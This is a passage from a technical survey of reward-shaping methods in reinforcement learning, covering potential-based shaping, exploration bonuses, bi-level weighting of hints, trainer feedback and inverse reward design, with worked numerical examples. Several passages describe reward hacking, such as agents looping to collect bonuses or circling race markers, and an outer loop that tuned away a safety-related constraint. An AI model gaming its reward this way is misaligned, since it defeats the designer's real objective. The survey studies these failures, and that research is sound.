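The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice then has no influence, so the agent can converge to the best policy as an unadvised learner would. With good advice, the method beat an unadvised learner on the 20 by 20 grid and on cart-pole. It still found the best policy with the bad adviser.

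The guarantee comes from removing the advice, so the method depends on when the advice is removed. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C, which controls that timing, to 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

### Taking a bonus back before the episode ends

Advice can also come from a reward based on a general rule, such as "go where you haven't been". Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. Such rewards usually depend on the agent's whole history, so a fixed function of the state can't represent them. They are also prone to reward hacking. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for seeing things it can't predict may sit in front of a television showing random images.

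Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay such a bonus in full on every step but the last, and then take all of it back. In an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the shaping reward on the last step is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting during the delay. In the corridor, the plain bonus of 0.5 for each step right made the agent loop forever. With the division, an agent on the direct route collects 0.5 on each of the first two steps and loses 0.5/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.17, on entering the goal. Discounted to the start, the bonuses and the loss are both 0.95, so they cancel. The route is worth 0.81 again, and a detour that reaches the goal two steps later is worth 0.66.

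In the proof, the final deduction cancels the bonuses the agent collects from time t onward. It also subtracts the bonuses collected before t, but the agent's action at time t can't change those. This requires that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later, an assumption Forbes and colleagues call "future-agnostic". Most exploration bonuses meet it, but empowerment, which rewards states according to how much the agent could do from them, does not. Episodes must also end for the deduction to be applied.

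The method cancels the bonuses only at the end of the episode so that the agent follows them for a while. If the agent learned immediately that they cancel out, it would ignore them. But if every bonus is positive, the last step carries a large penalty, and the agent at first learns to avoid places where episodes end, including the goal. The normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that on average neither the ordinary steps nor the last one is rewarded or penalised.

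Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the idea by letting the agent return each bonus after any delay, or in instalments, as long as it returns the whole bonus exactly once and never before receiving it. They proved that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policy can be written in this form. Both papers used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a state was α/n, where n is the number of visits to it in the episode. The table gives the results for the largest bonus, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

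| Exploration bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Returned at the end | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Returned at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Returned after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Returned after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Returned after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
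| Returned after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

All six versions that return the bonus have the same guarantee, but one never learned the task and another settled on routes about 15 steps longer than necessary. The ranking also changed with the setting. With a smaller bonus (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99), the plain bonus converged after 1.46 million steps and the normalised end-of-episode version after 1.67 million, though the normalised version's final routes were slightly shorter. Forbes and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the delay.

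In a second task, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards states where a neural network still makes large prediction errors. The plain bonus distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. With the normalised deduction, the agent did as well as with no bonus, but no better.

### Correcting a bonus from the agent's own value estimates

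The deduction has a weakness in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a deduction about 23,000 times its size at the end. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find them reliably. When the deduction came at the end of the episode, the agent never scored. Making the deduction after a single step worked better, but not as well as the plain bonus. They also tried letting the bonus fade to zero halfway through training, following Behboudian and colleagues. The agent did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus neared zero, and never recovered.

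Their alternative, ADOPS, leaves a bonus unchanged unless it would change the ranking of the actions. The agent estimates values separately for the task reward and the bonus. At each step, ADOPS compares the action with the agent's current policy in two stages.

1. It compares their values on the task reward alone.
2. It compares their combined values, with the bonus included. If an action is worse on the task reward but no worse in combination, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is just worse again. If an action is at least as good on the task reward but worse in combination, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are equal.

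In cell 1 of the corridor, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.73. Suppose the agent's policy is to go right and the only bonus is 0.5 for going left. Going left would then be worth 1.23, more than going right, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.17. It would leave a bonus of 0.1 unchanged, because going left would still be worth only 0.83. The total bonus may therefore depend on what the agent does, which earlier potential-based methods ruled out. ADOPS also doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions.

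For the guarantee to hold, Forbes and colleagues assume that training never settles on a policy if the agent would clearly prefer one that differs by a single action in a single state. They also assume that the value estimates converge. Early in training, these estimates are poor and can make ADOPS penalise a good action, so one version gradually increases the correction from zero at the start of training to full strength at the end.

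In 20 runs per version on *Montezuma's Revenge*, every form of ADOPS finished with a higher average score than the plain bonus and significantly beat the fading bonus. The phased-in version did best, and its lead over the plain bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.038). These results cover only one game and one kind of bonus, but the other policy-preserving methods had all failed to improve on the plain bonus in that game.

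### Potentials over what the agent knows

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for learning something, which an ordinary potential cannot capture because it depends only on the agent's current state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) expands the state to include the agent's entire history of states, actions and rewards. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent starts with beliefs about which task it faces and updates them as it acts. A policy for this larger process is a complete learning algorithm, since it specifies an action after any experience.

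The value of a state then has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is how much the agent's experience adds to that. Searching an empty part of a maze adds value of information because less of the maze is left to search, but watching random images adds none, however surprising they are. A designer's bonus for being near the goal signals the value of opportunity, and a curiosity bonus signals the value of information. Either bonus can mislead the agent when it doesn't match the real value.

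The shaping reward is a difference of potentials as before, but over histories:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is everything the agent has experienced up to time t. One of their examples sets φ to the number of different states the agent has ever visited. With γ = 0.99 and ten states visited, reaching a new one earns 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and returning to an old one costs 0.1. Once the agent has seen every state, each step costs the same whatever it does. Since episodes in the example always last 50 steps, the bonus no longer favours any policy.

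Lidayan and colleagues give two guarantees. In meta-learning, where training searches for a good learning algorithm across many tasks, a potential over histories never changes which algorithm is best. The second guarantee covers ordinary training on one task and requires a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. The total rise of such a potential is limited, so the agent can't keep collecting reward from it. Bahrpeyma restates this guarantee as an approximate one. For any margin, however small, the policy that is best with shaping stays within that margin of the best task return after some point in training. The count of visited states meets both conditions, but a measure of the agent's current surprise doesn't, because it can fall and rise again.

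Lidayan and colleagues tested the first guarantee on a bandit problem, a choice between options that each give a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. Shaping helped a meta-learning agent find the best strategy. They tested the second guarantee on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Shaping improved exploration there without reward hacking. Both problems are small, and the researchers designed the potentials with the two parts of value in mind.

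### Learning a potential from data

Other methods learn the potential itself, whereas the constructions so far convert a bonus that someone has supplied. Bahrpeyma describes a family of methods, including one by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), that derive the potential from the agent's own value estimates as these improve. They use value estimates because the ideal potential of each state is its optimal value. Researchers have also built potentials from demonstrations and from formal descriptions of the order in which an agent should reach its subgoals.

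Müller and Kudenko, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, take the judgements from a vision-language model, a program that reads images and text. The designer writes a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. During training, the system repeatedly picks two camera images of the robot and asks the model which is closer to that goal. It fits a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, and turns the reward model's output R(s) into a potential:

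Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(R(s)), with Φ = 0 at end states.

The function σ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. The task reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the agent still earns at least 0.1 on that step even if it loses the whole potential.

The models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and made many mistakes. On 10,000 image pairs per task, they agreed with the true ranking between 48% and 75% of the time, where always naming the same image would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers. Shaping still sped up learning, compared with the task reward alone, on the five simulated robot tasks where accuracy was above chance. Adding the output of a similarly learned reward model directly to the task reward helped in two of those tasks and hindered learning in the other three. As the theory predicts, with the potential-based form, errors that could have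 changed the final policy affected only the speed of learning.

In a further test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the shaped agent at first did worse than the unshaped agent, but it still learned the task and later did better. The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping made the agent explore more. If so, some of the speed-up in their main results may come from extra exploration rather than from the information the vision-language model provided about drawers and doors.

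### When old experience meets a new potential

Müller and Kudenko's agent, like many modern ones, stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly. The reward in each stored step includes a potential difference that may be out of date.

Suppose a revision doubles the corridor's potentials from 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 to 0, 1, 2 and 0. One way to refresh the stored steps is to use the new potential for the arrival state and keep the old one for the departure state. The step from cell 0 to cell 1 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. After discounting, the round trip earns 0.45. Repeating it forever is worth about 2.37, while the direct route to the goal is worth 2.07. The agent therefore does better by circling, as in the bicycle example, even though each reward looks like a potential difference. Bahrpeyma points out that neither the fixed nor the time-varying theorem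 covers this mixture, because what the agent gains on arriving at a state no longer matches what it loses on leaving.

Leaving the stored rewards unchanged doesn't entirely avoid the problem. If most of the stored steps into cell 1 were recorded after the revision and most of the steps out of it were recorded before, the agent trains on the same mismatched pair.

If both halves are updated, the round trip earns 0.9 and then −1, which is worth 0 after discounting. Every stored step then follows the formula for a single fixed potential, so the original theorem applies for as long as that version is in use. Müller and Kudenko do this by recomputing the stored shaping rewards each time they retrain the potential. The agent works through a series of fixed problems with the same best policies but different action values, rather than the time-varying process of Devlin and Kudenko. After each revision,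 the agent's value network has to unlearn the offset from the old potential and learn the new one. The theorems don't determine how often a designer can revise the potential before the network fails to adjust in time.

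## The view that the task reward should decide how much shaping to use

Potential-based shaping stops a bad hint from changing the goal, but the hint can still slow learning. People's hints are often partly right. For example, rewarding a delivery robot for getting closer to the door helps in an open corridor but not where a wall blocks the straight path. The view in this section is that the agent should use a hint only where it improves measured success at the task.

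Designers already adjust shaping rewards by hand according to how well the agent does the task. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the shooting game Doom, where a designer has to assign reward values to picking up objects, losing health and using ammunition. Nobody knows the right values in advance, so the designer trains an agent, checks how well it plays, changes the values and trains again. A program can make these adjustments within a single training run. It can also set a different weight for every state, which would take a person far too long.

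### A learned weight for each bonus

Hu and colleagues train the policy on

r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a),

where f is the designed reward and z is a learned function that gives a weight for each action in each state. Training alternates between the inner problem of improving the policy on this sum and the outer problem of adjusting z to raise the policy's return on r alone.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Action A has a task reward of 1 and no bonus, and action B has a task reward of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.5. If the bonus has weight z, the agent values A at 1 and B at 0.8 + 0.5z, so it picks A, the better action, only if z is below 0.4. At z = 1, the agent values B at 1.3, so it picks B and gives up 0.2 of task reward.

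If the agent always takes the action that looks best, a small change in z usually has no effect. Lowering z from 1 to 0.9 still leaves B ahead, so the task return gives no sign that 0.9 is an improvement. This changes when the agent chooses with probabilities. Let it pick A with probability p = σ(θ), starting from θ = 0 and p = 0.5. One step of policy training with a learning rate of 1 changes θ by

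p(1 − p)(0.2 − 0.5z).

At z = 1, this lowers p to 0.481, for an expected task reward of 0.8963. At z = 0.9, p falls only to 0.484, and the expected task reward is 0.8969. The lower weight gives a slightly higher task reward, so the outer level reduces z. The same is true at every value of z, so the outer level keeps lowering it past 0.4 and eventually below zero. The bonus for B then becomes a penalty, and the agent learns to pick A faster than it would from the task reward alone.

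In a longer task, the outer gradient has two factors, which Hu and colleagues multiply and average over the states and actions the agent meets. One is the value of the action under r alone, which the agent can estimate from experience. The other is how much the probability of the action would change if z changed. That is harder to get, because the policy depends on z only through the training it has had. They approximate it in three ways:

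1. Explicit mapping feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input, so the effect of a change in weight can be read off directly. This is the cheapest.
2. Meta-gradient learning works out how the last policy update depended on z and treats everything before that update as fixed. The one-step calculation above is an example.
3. Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries forward the effect of z on all earlier updates, which takes more computation.

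### Experiments with helpful and harmful bonuses

Hu and colleagues used a version of cart-pole with a task reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and each result is an average over 20 runs. The designed reward gave the agent 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned, which helps keep it balanced. When the agent could only push left or right, an unshaped learner levelled off at about 170 steps, and every shaping method came close to 200. When the agent could choose any amount of force, the two meta-gradient methods raised the average weight on the designed reward from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

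They then reversed the advice, giving −0.1 for pushes that reduced the lean. Agents that simply added this to the task reward, or converted it with the 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, performed poorly throughout training. When the agent could choose the force freely, explicit mapping reached 130 steps and the meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to the unshaped learner's result. In the left-or-right version, the meta-gradient methods did better than the unshaped learner. The learned weights had turned negative, as in the one-step example, which made the harmful advice useful. Agents retrained with these weights in place from the start learned faster and ended with better policies than the unshaped learner.

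The method did less well with bonuses drawn at random between −1 and 1. In the left-or-right version, all three forms reached 150 steps, which beat the other shaping methods but fell short of the 170 the agent reached without shaping. A weight can reverse a consistent error, but random bonuses contain no useful information to recover, and the agent loses time while the weights adjust.

Hu and colleagues also tried a single weight for the whole task. When the bonus was good everywhere or bad everywhere, the agent learned faster and better with the single weight than with any of their own three methods. The single weight did worse only when they made the bonus helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left. A designer who doubts only the size or sign of a bonus is therefore better off learning one weight, but separate weights are worth the trouble when the bonus helps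 in some states and hurts in others.

### Learning the whole combination

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, argue that potential-based shaping offers too little. They prove that it leaves the average update in policy-gradient training unchanged and can make single updates noisier. Their own method, BARFI, trains the policy on

u(s, a) + v(s)r(s, a) + w(s)f(s, a),

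where u, v and w are all learned. The outer level can therefore reweight the task reward as well as the designed one, and can add a reward of its own. As before, it scores the resulting policy on r alone.

Many combinations lead to the same best score, including one that ignores the designed reward. To choose among them, BARFI also learns the discount factor used in policy training and subtracts a penalty proportional to it from the outer score. With a discount factor near zero, only the immediate reward counts, so a combination can produce a good policy only if its immediate reward identifies the right action. A reward of −1 on every step would not do this, because it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

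BARFI gets the outer gradient from the finished policy instead of from the last few updates. Once policy training has settled, its average update is zero. If the weight changes slightly, the policy has to shift by just enough to make the update zero again. For a single weight z and a single policy parameter θ, the shift is

dθ/dz = −A/H,

where A is the change in the update per unit of z, and H is the change in the update per unit of θ. Mathematicians call this an implicit gradient.

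In the one-step example, the agent would keep growing more certain of one action and never settle, so suppose the update also subtracts 0.1θ, which pulls the agent back towards even odds. At z = 0.4 the two actions are tied, and the policy settles at θ = 0. There A is −0.125 and H is −0.1, so dθ/dz is −1.25. Raising the weight by 0.01 would move θ to −0.0125 and reduce the task reward by about 0.0006, so the outer level lowers the weight. With a neural network, H becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every policy parameter. BARFI approximates the effect of its inverse without storing the matrix, so the computation and memory for each outer update grow linearly with the number of parameters.

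Gupta and colleagues tested bonuses for copying a good policy and for copying a bad one. In Mountain Car, they also tested a bonus for moving fast, which is only loosely related to reaching the top. Cart-pole scores are out of 500, and Mountain Car scores are out of 1.

| Task and bonus | Bonus added directly | Potential-based form | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, copy a good policy | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
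| Cart-pole, copy a bad policy | 9.0 | 500 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, copy a good policy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, move fast | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Only BARFI did well in all four cases, though its cart-pole score was slightly lower than plain addition's when the bonus was good. The potential-based column is a poor test of potentials over states because these bonuses also depend on the action. Gupta and colleagues put them directly into the formula γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a), without the correction at action selection that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had shown to be necessary. An agent that always follows good advice therefore receives (γ − 1) times the bonus at each step, which is a small penalty.

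In a grid task with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, the researchers added a bonus of 50 for entering the central cell, which encourages an agent to circle around the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for this bonus. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the designed reward was a penalty for effort in the joints. All the methods learned with the usual penalty, but when the researchers quadrupled it, only BARFI and a variant that needs more computation made progress.

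### Rewards that make up for a weak learner

The outer level scores whatever policy the learning algorithm produces, so it can also compensate for flaws in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues discuss two such flaws. Popular policy-gradient methods leave out part of the discounting because this lets them learn from less data, but the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective. Other methods reuse data from a different policy and correct only partly for the difference. In both cases, Gupta and colleagues prove that if the learned functions are flexible enough, some combination of reward and discount factor would turn the flawed update into the correct one. They don't prove that training will find that combination.

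If this view is right, the best reward to train on can differ from the task reward even when the task reward is perfect. Researchers call the search for this training reward the optimal reward problem. Sorg and colleagues (2010), according to Bahrpeyma, treated the designer's reward as something to adjust to help an agent with limited abilities, and improved it by gradient ascent while the agent learned. Zheng and colleagues (2018) derived a similar method for policy-gradient agents, which learns an additional reward from scratch. Learning from scratch avoids the designer's mistakes, but the outer level must then learn from the task reward everything the designer could have supplied.

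In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) use a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the shaping reward. In their method, ROSA, this agent, called the Shaper, observes the state and chooses a number, which the first agent, the Controller, receives as extra reward. On the next step, the Controller loses the same number divided by γ. The one-step version of Forbes and colleagues' returned bonus is taken back in the same way, but in ROSA the Shaper learns what number to choose.

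The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, minus a fixed penalty each time it switches the shaping on, so it learns to intervene only in states where this makes a difference. It also gets a bonus when the Controller reaches a rarely visited state, so it can learn before the Controller has found the goal. Mguni and colleagues prove that the shaping doesn't change the best policy, provided that the Shaper's number is zero whenever the shaping switches on or off.

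### Beliefs that fade with evidence

A designer can also state a hint as a belief about the reward, which the agent revises as it collects evidence. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Marom and Rosman (2018) that adds prior beliefs to the agent's estimate of the reward and reduces their influence as the agent gains experience. In a simplified version, suppose the designer believes that a certain step gives a reward of 0.5 and gives this belief the weight of ten observations. If the reward is actually 0, the agent's estimate after n observations is 5/(10 + n), which falls to 0.25 after 10 observations and to 0.05 after 90.

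Under suitable conditions, an agent that uses Q-learning with these beliefs learns the best policy for the original task. Behboudian and colleagues' method, which removes advice on a schedule, has a similar guarantee, but the designer has to choose the schedule. With beliefs, the advice fades fastest where the agent has the most experience. The designer still has to decide how many observations a belief is worth, and a wrong belief worth 10,000 observations instead of ten could persist through the whole training run.

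Fading also removes helpful bonuses. In a task with a sparse reward, even steps towards the goal usually get a reward of 0, so the evidence counts against a helpful bonus as much as a harmful one. A helpful bonus therefore has to get the agent to the goal before the bonus fades. Ma and colleagues (2025), as Bahrpeyma describes their work, base the size of the shaping reward on estimated success rates, which they draw at random from distributions that narrow as data comes in. The shaping reward varies a lot early in training, which encourages exploration, and becomes reliable later.

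### Adding a trainer's feedback to a task reward

In the methods so far, a person writes the hint, and the program learns how far to trust it. A program can also learn the hint from a person and use a written task reward. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove. A model, Ĥ(s, a), learns to predict this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone call the task reward "poor yet flawless" and human feedback rich but flawed. A trainer can see at once that a move was good, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards. In earlier tests, TAMER agents learned quickly, but many agents trained on the task reward later outperformed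 them.

Knox and Stone tried eight ways to combine the two on Mountain Car, with models from two trainers, one typical of a group of 19 and one the best of the group. Four of them were largely successful:

- adding βĤ to the task reward
- adding βĤ to the action values, both for choosing actions and for learning
- adding βĤ to the action values only for choosing actions
- letting Ĥ choose the action with probability β

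The weight β shrank by 2% after each episode in all but the second of the eight methods. Adding the feedback only when the agent chose an action gave the highest total reward with both trainers' models. Knox and Stone also turned the feedback into a potential for each state, and this method had the least influence of the eight. They suggest that a trainer's feedback shows which action is better in a given state but contains little information about which states are better.

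Two years later, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, added cart-pole and a wide range of values for β. The two methods that affected only the choice of action again did best, and adding the feedback to the reward did worst. On cart-pole, adding the feedback to the reward made no significant difference even with the best value of β they tried. They argue that people add feedback to a reward to guide exploration, but that this guides it only indirectly and distorts the values the agent learns. Biasing the choice of action guides exploration directly and leaves those values accurate.

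A trainer could also step in at any time. The program records the situations in which the trainer recently gave feedback, gives Ĥ more influence in similar situations, and gradually reduces this influence when no new feedback comes. Agents trained this way did better than agents without a trainer on both tasks. But each condition had only three runs, and the trainer was one of the two researchers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

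In these experiments the weight depends on time or on recent feedback. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the task reward to choose how to apply shaping. They suspect that the ranking Knox and Stone found may hold only when the trainer makes few errors. Their program therefore uses one of the four kinds of combination in each episode, choosing those with a higher task return more often. They tested it on cart-pole and a small Pac-Man game, with simulated and real trainers, and report that it compared well with using any single method. But training with people is slow, and one run on a five-by-five Pac-Man board took about an hour and a half on average.

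*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) extended trainer feedback to Atari games, where the agent sees only images. A person reviews recorded play and marks actions and states as good or bad. A neural network with several output branches, each trained on a different random sample of the marks, learns to predict them. The agent gets an extra reward of 1 for taking the best action in a state, but only if the branches agree closely enough on which action is best. In Bowling, the agent scored about 180, against about 150 for a human expert, and in Skiing it matched the expert. Requiring agreement protects the agent in unfamiliar states, where the branches disagree, but gives little protection against a trainer's consistent mistakes, because every branch learns them.

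### When the task reward can't judge

An algorithm can use the task reward to evaluate a hint only if the agent receives that reward. If the agent is rewarded only for success and never succeeds, every action has a value of zero under r, and the outer gradient is zero too. In Hu and colleagues' cart-pole task, the agent is penalised whenever the pole falls, so most early episodes provide evidence about the hint. BARFI starts with a warm-up period on the plain sum of the two rewards, so it relies on the designed reward before it can evaluate it. If a hint keeps the agent away from the goal during this period, the agent doesn't collect the rewards that would show the hint is harmful.

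Correction from the task reward can also come too late. In the one-step example, if the agent already picks the worse action 99% of the time, the update to the shaping weight is about 600 times smaller than when it picks each action half the time, because the agent hardly ever tries the better action.

Even when there is enough evidence, the outer level needs extra computation. Bahrpeyma adds that when the outer level compares training runs, chance differences between them can be mistaken for effects of the reward. To reduce the computation, *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a general two-level method, with reward shaping as one application, that does not need the matrix of second derivatives, the quantity H that BARFI has to approximate. Other work changes what the outer level adjusts or measures. Wang and colleagues (2025), whom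 Bahrpeyma reviews, use a teacher program that changes the reward weights as the agent's ability grows, and report better results than with hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and real off-road driving. A reward tuned on the training environments may suit only those, so *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on them with the shaped reward but adjusts the shaping by a separate validation score.

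Most of these methods also give up the guarantee of the previous two sections. Bahrpeyma counts six reviewed methods that adjust a shaping reward according to measured performance, and finds no proof that any of them leaves the best policy exactly unchanged. For ROSA, he accepts only a proof of convergence under certain assumptions, though Mguni and colleagues say they have shown more. He doesn't regard adjusting the shaping and preserving the best policy as incompatible, but a designer can't do both just by multiplying a potential-based reward by a changing weight. If the weight falls after the agent enters a promising state, the agent loses less on leaving than it gained on arriving, so it can profit from a loop, as it could with the half-updated potentials in the previous section. The weight has to multiply the potential itself, so that the agent gains and loses the same amount for each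 state.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) trains language models with an outer loop that searches for the best weights on scores for individual words or word fragments, and argues that these scores can take the potential-based form. Shaping of that form would preserve the policy that is optimal under the reward model, even where the reward model is wrong.

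The view depends mainly on r being the right measure of success. Hu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with a designed reward for keeping the average force in the joints below a limit. Other researchers had introduced that limit as a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues were interested only in its effect on the task reward. On a hopping robot, their two meta-gradient methods first reduced the force, then raised it again when this lowered the score, and ended up scoring far higher than the other methods. This was a success as a test of weighting, but it would have been a failure if the limit had been there to protect the motors or people nearby, because the outer level corrects for any hint that lowers r. Methods that turn task performance into a constraint, such as HEPO, rely on r in the same way. When r leaves out something that matters, or when nobody can write an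 r at all, the evidence for correcting a designed reward has to come from people.

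## The view that a designed reward is a first guess for people to correct

For many tasks, nobody can write a task reward. A self-driving car has to balance safety, speed, comfort and the law, and no sensor measures whether it has struck the right balance. The designer still has to write some reward, and it will contain mistakes. The designer can't weight that reward by a measure of success, as in the previous section, because no such measure exists. Potential-based shaping would preserve the mistakes, as it did with the glass in the corridor.

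On this view, people should need fewer comparisons to correct a designed reward than to teach a reward model the whole task, because the designer usually knows most of what matters and the mistakes often concern only a few situations. Discarding the designed reward and learning from comparisons alone wastes the designer's knowledge.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give an example of what a reward learned from scratch can miss. A simulated robot has to water all the tomatoes on a small grid, and simulated judges compare its attempts. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that attempts that water more tomatoes are better, but it rewarded every step spent on a tomato cell, so the robot stayed on one tomato. A designer can prevent this with one line of code that rewards only the first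 visit to each tomato.

### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent should treat a designed reward as evidence about the true objective, not as its definition. Designers check a reward in the situations they have in mind, so it is a good guide to behaviour only there. Their example is a robot that must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

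They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the training environment:

P(designed reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the designed reward produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer can choose between two rewards, one that sends the robot around a lawn and one that sends it across. The way around is worth 5. The way across is worth 3 if people dislike driving on grass and 6 if they don't mind. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass picks the first reward with probability σ(5 − 3), or 0.88, and a designer who doesn't mind picks it with probability σ(5 − 6), or 0.27. If the robot starts with even odds and then receives the first reward, it should believe that people dislike grass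 with probability 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The training map has no lava, so a designer who fears lava is as likely to write this reward as one who doesn't, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

The robot still has to decide how to act when it is unsure of the true reward. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the true reward subtracts 10 for crossing lava. The straight route is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 6 either way. The straight route is worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible true rewards and plan for the worst of them, which favours the detour. Planning for the worst case at each step worked better than planning for it over a whole route. In whole-route planning, a single reward in the sample has to give low values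 to every kind of terrain at once.

They tested the method on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All methods did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. In another test, two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for some new cells. The literal robot could head for cells that only one sensor identified as the target, while the robot using the method went to a target that both identified.

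The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. No human designers took part in the tests. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, training a policy against a set of plausible rewards without inferring the designer's intention.

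*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same model of the designer to get more information out of people. Designers write a separate reward for each training environment, and the method combines these as independent pieces of evidence. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people needed 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. The results also had 69.8% less regret, meaning true reward lost compared with the best behaviour, in environments outside the training set. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. In the grid world, the researchers showed participants the behaviour to aim for, so that study tested how well people can turn a known goal into numbers, not whether they know what they want.

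A single written reward also reveals little about second-best options. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a designer building an assistant that buys flights. She penalises price and stopovers, but forgets overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one in testing. Her reward doesn't show whether she would pay more to avoid them. In their method, she chooses between two candidate rewards that would lead the assistant to buy different, imperfect flights, such as a cheap overnight one and a more expensive daytime one. With simulated designers, a few such choices were enough to outperform the original method.

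A designer may also miss a reward's flaws by testing it in the wrong environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes the test environments where revising the reward would be most informative. In a study of simplified driving with 14 robotics experts, these environments led to fewer collisions and other violations than random or difficult-looking ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash.

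### Adding a correction to the reward

All of these methods need someone who can write rewards or choose between them. More people can judge which of two attempts is better, and a correction term can be trained on those judgments.

Suppose an agent is learning a boat race, and the designed reward includes points for passing markers. Circling a group of markers scores 12, and finishing the race scores 10. A person who watches both attempts prefers the one that finishes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the designed reward gives this choice a probability of σ(10 − 12), or 0.12. A correction term that subtracts 4 from the score for circling lowers it to 8 and raises the probability to σ(10 − 8), or 0.88. The loss on this comparison falls from 2.13 to 0.13, and an agent that maximises the corrected reward finishes the race.

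Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the designed reward r⁰ fixed and train a neural network r′ to supply the correction:

corrected reward = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

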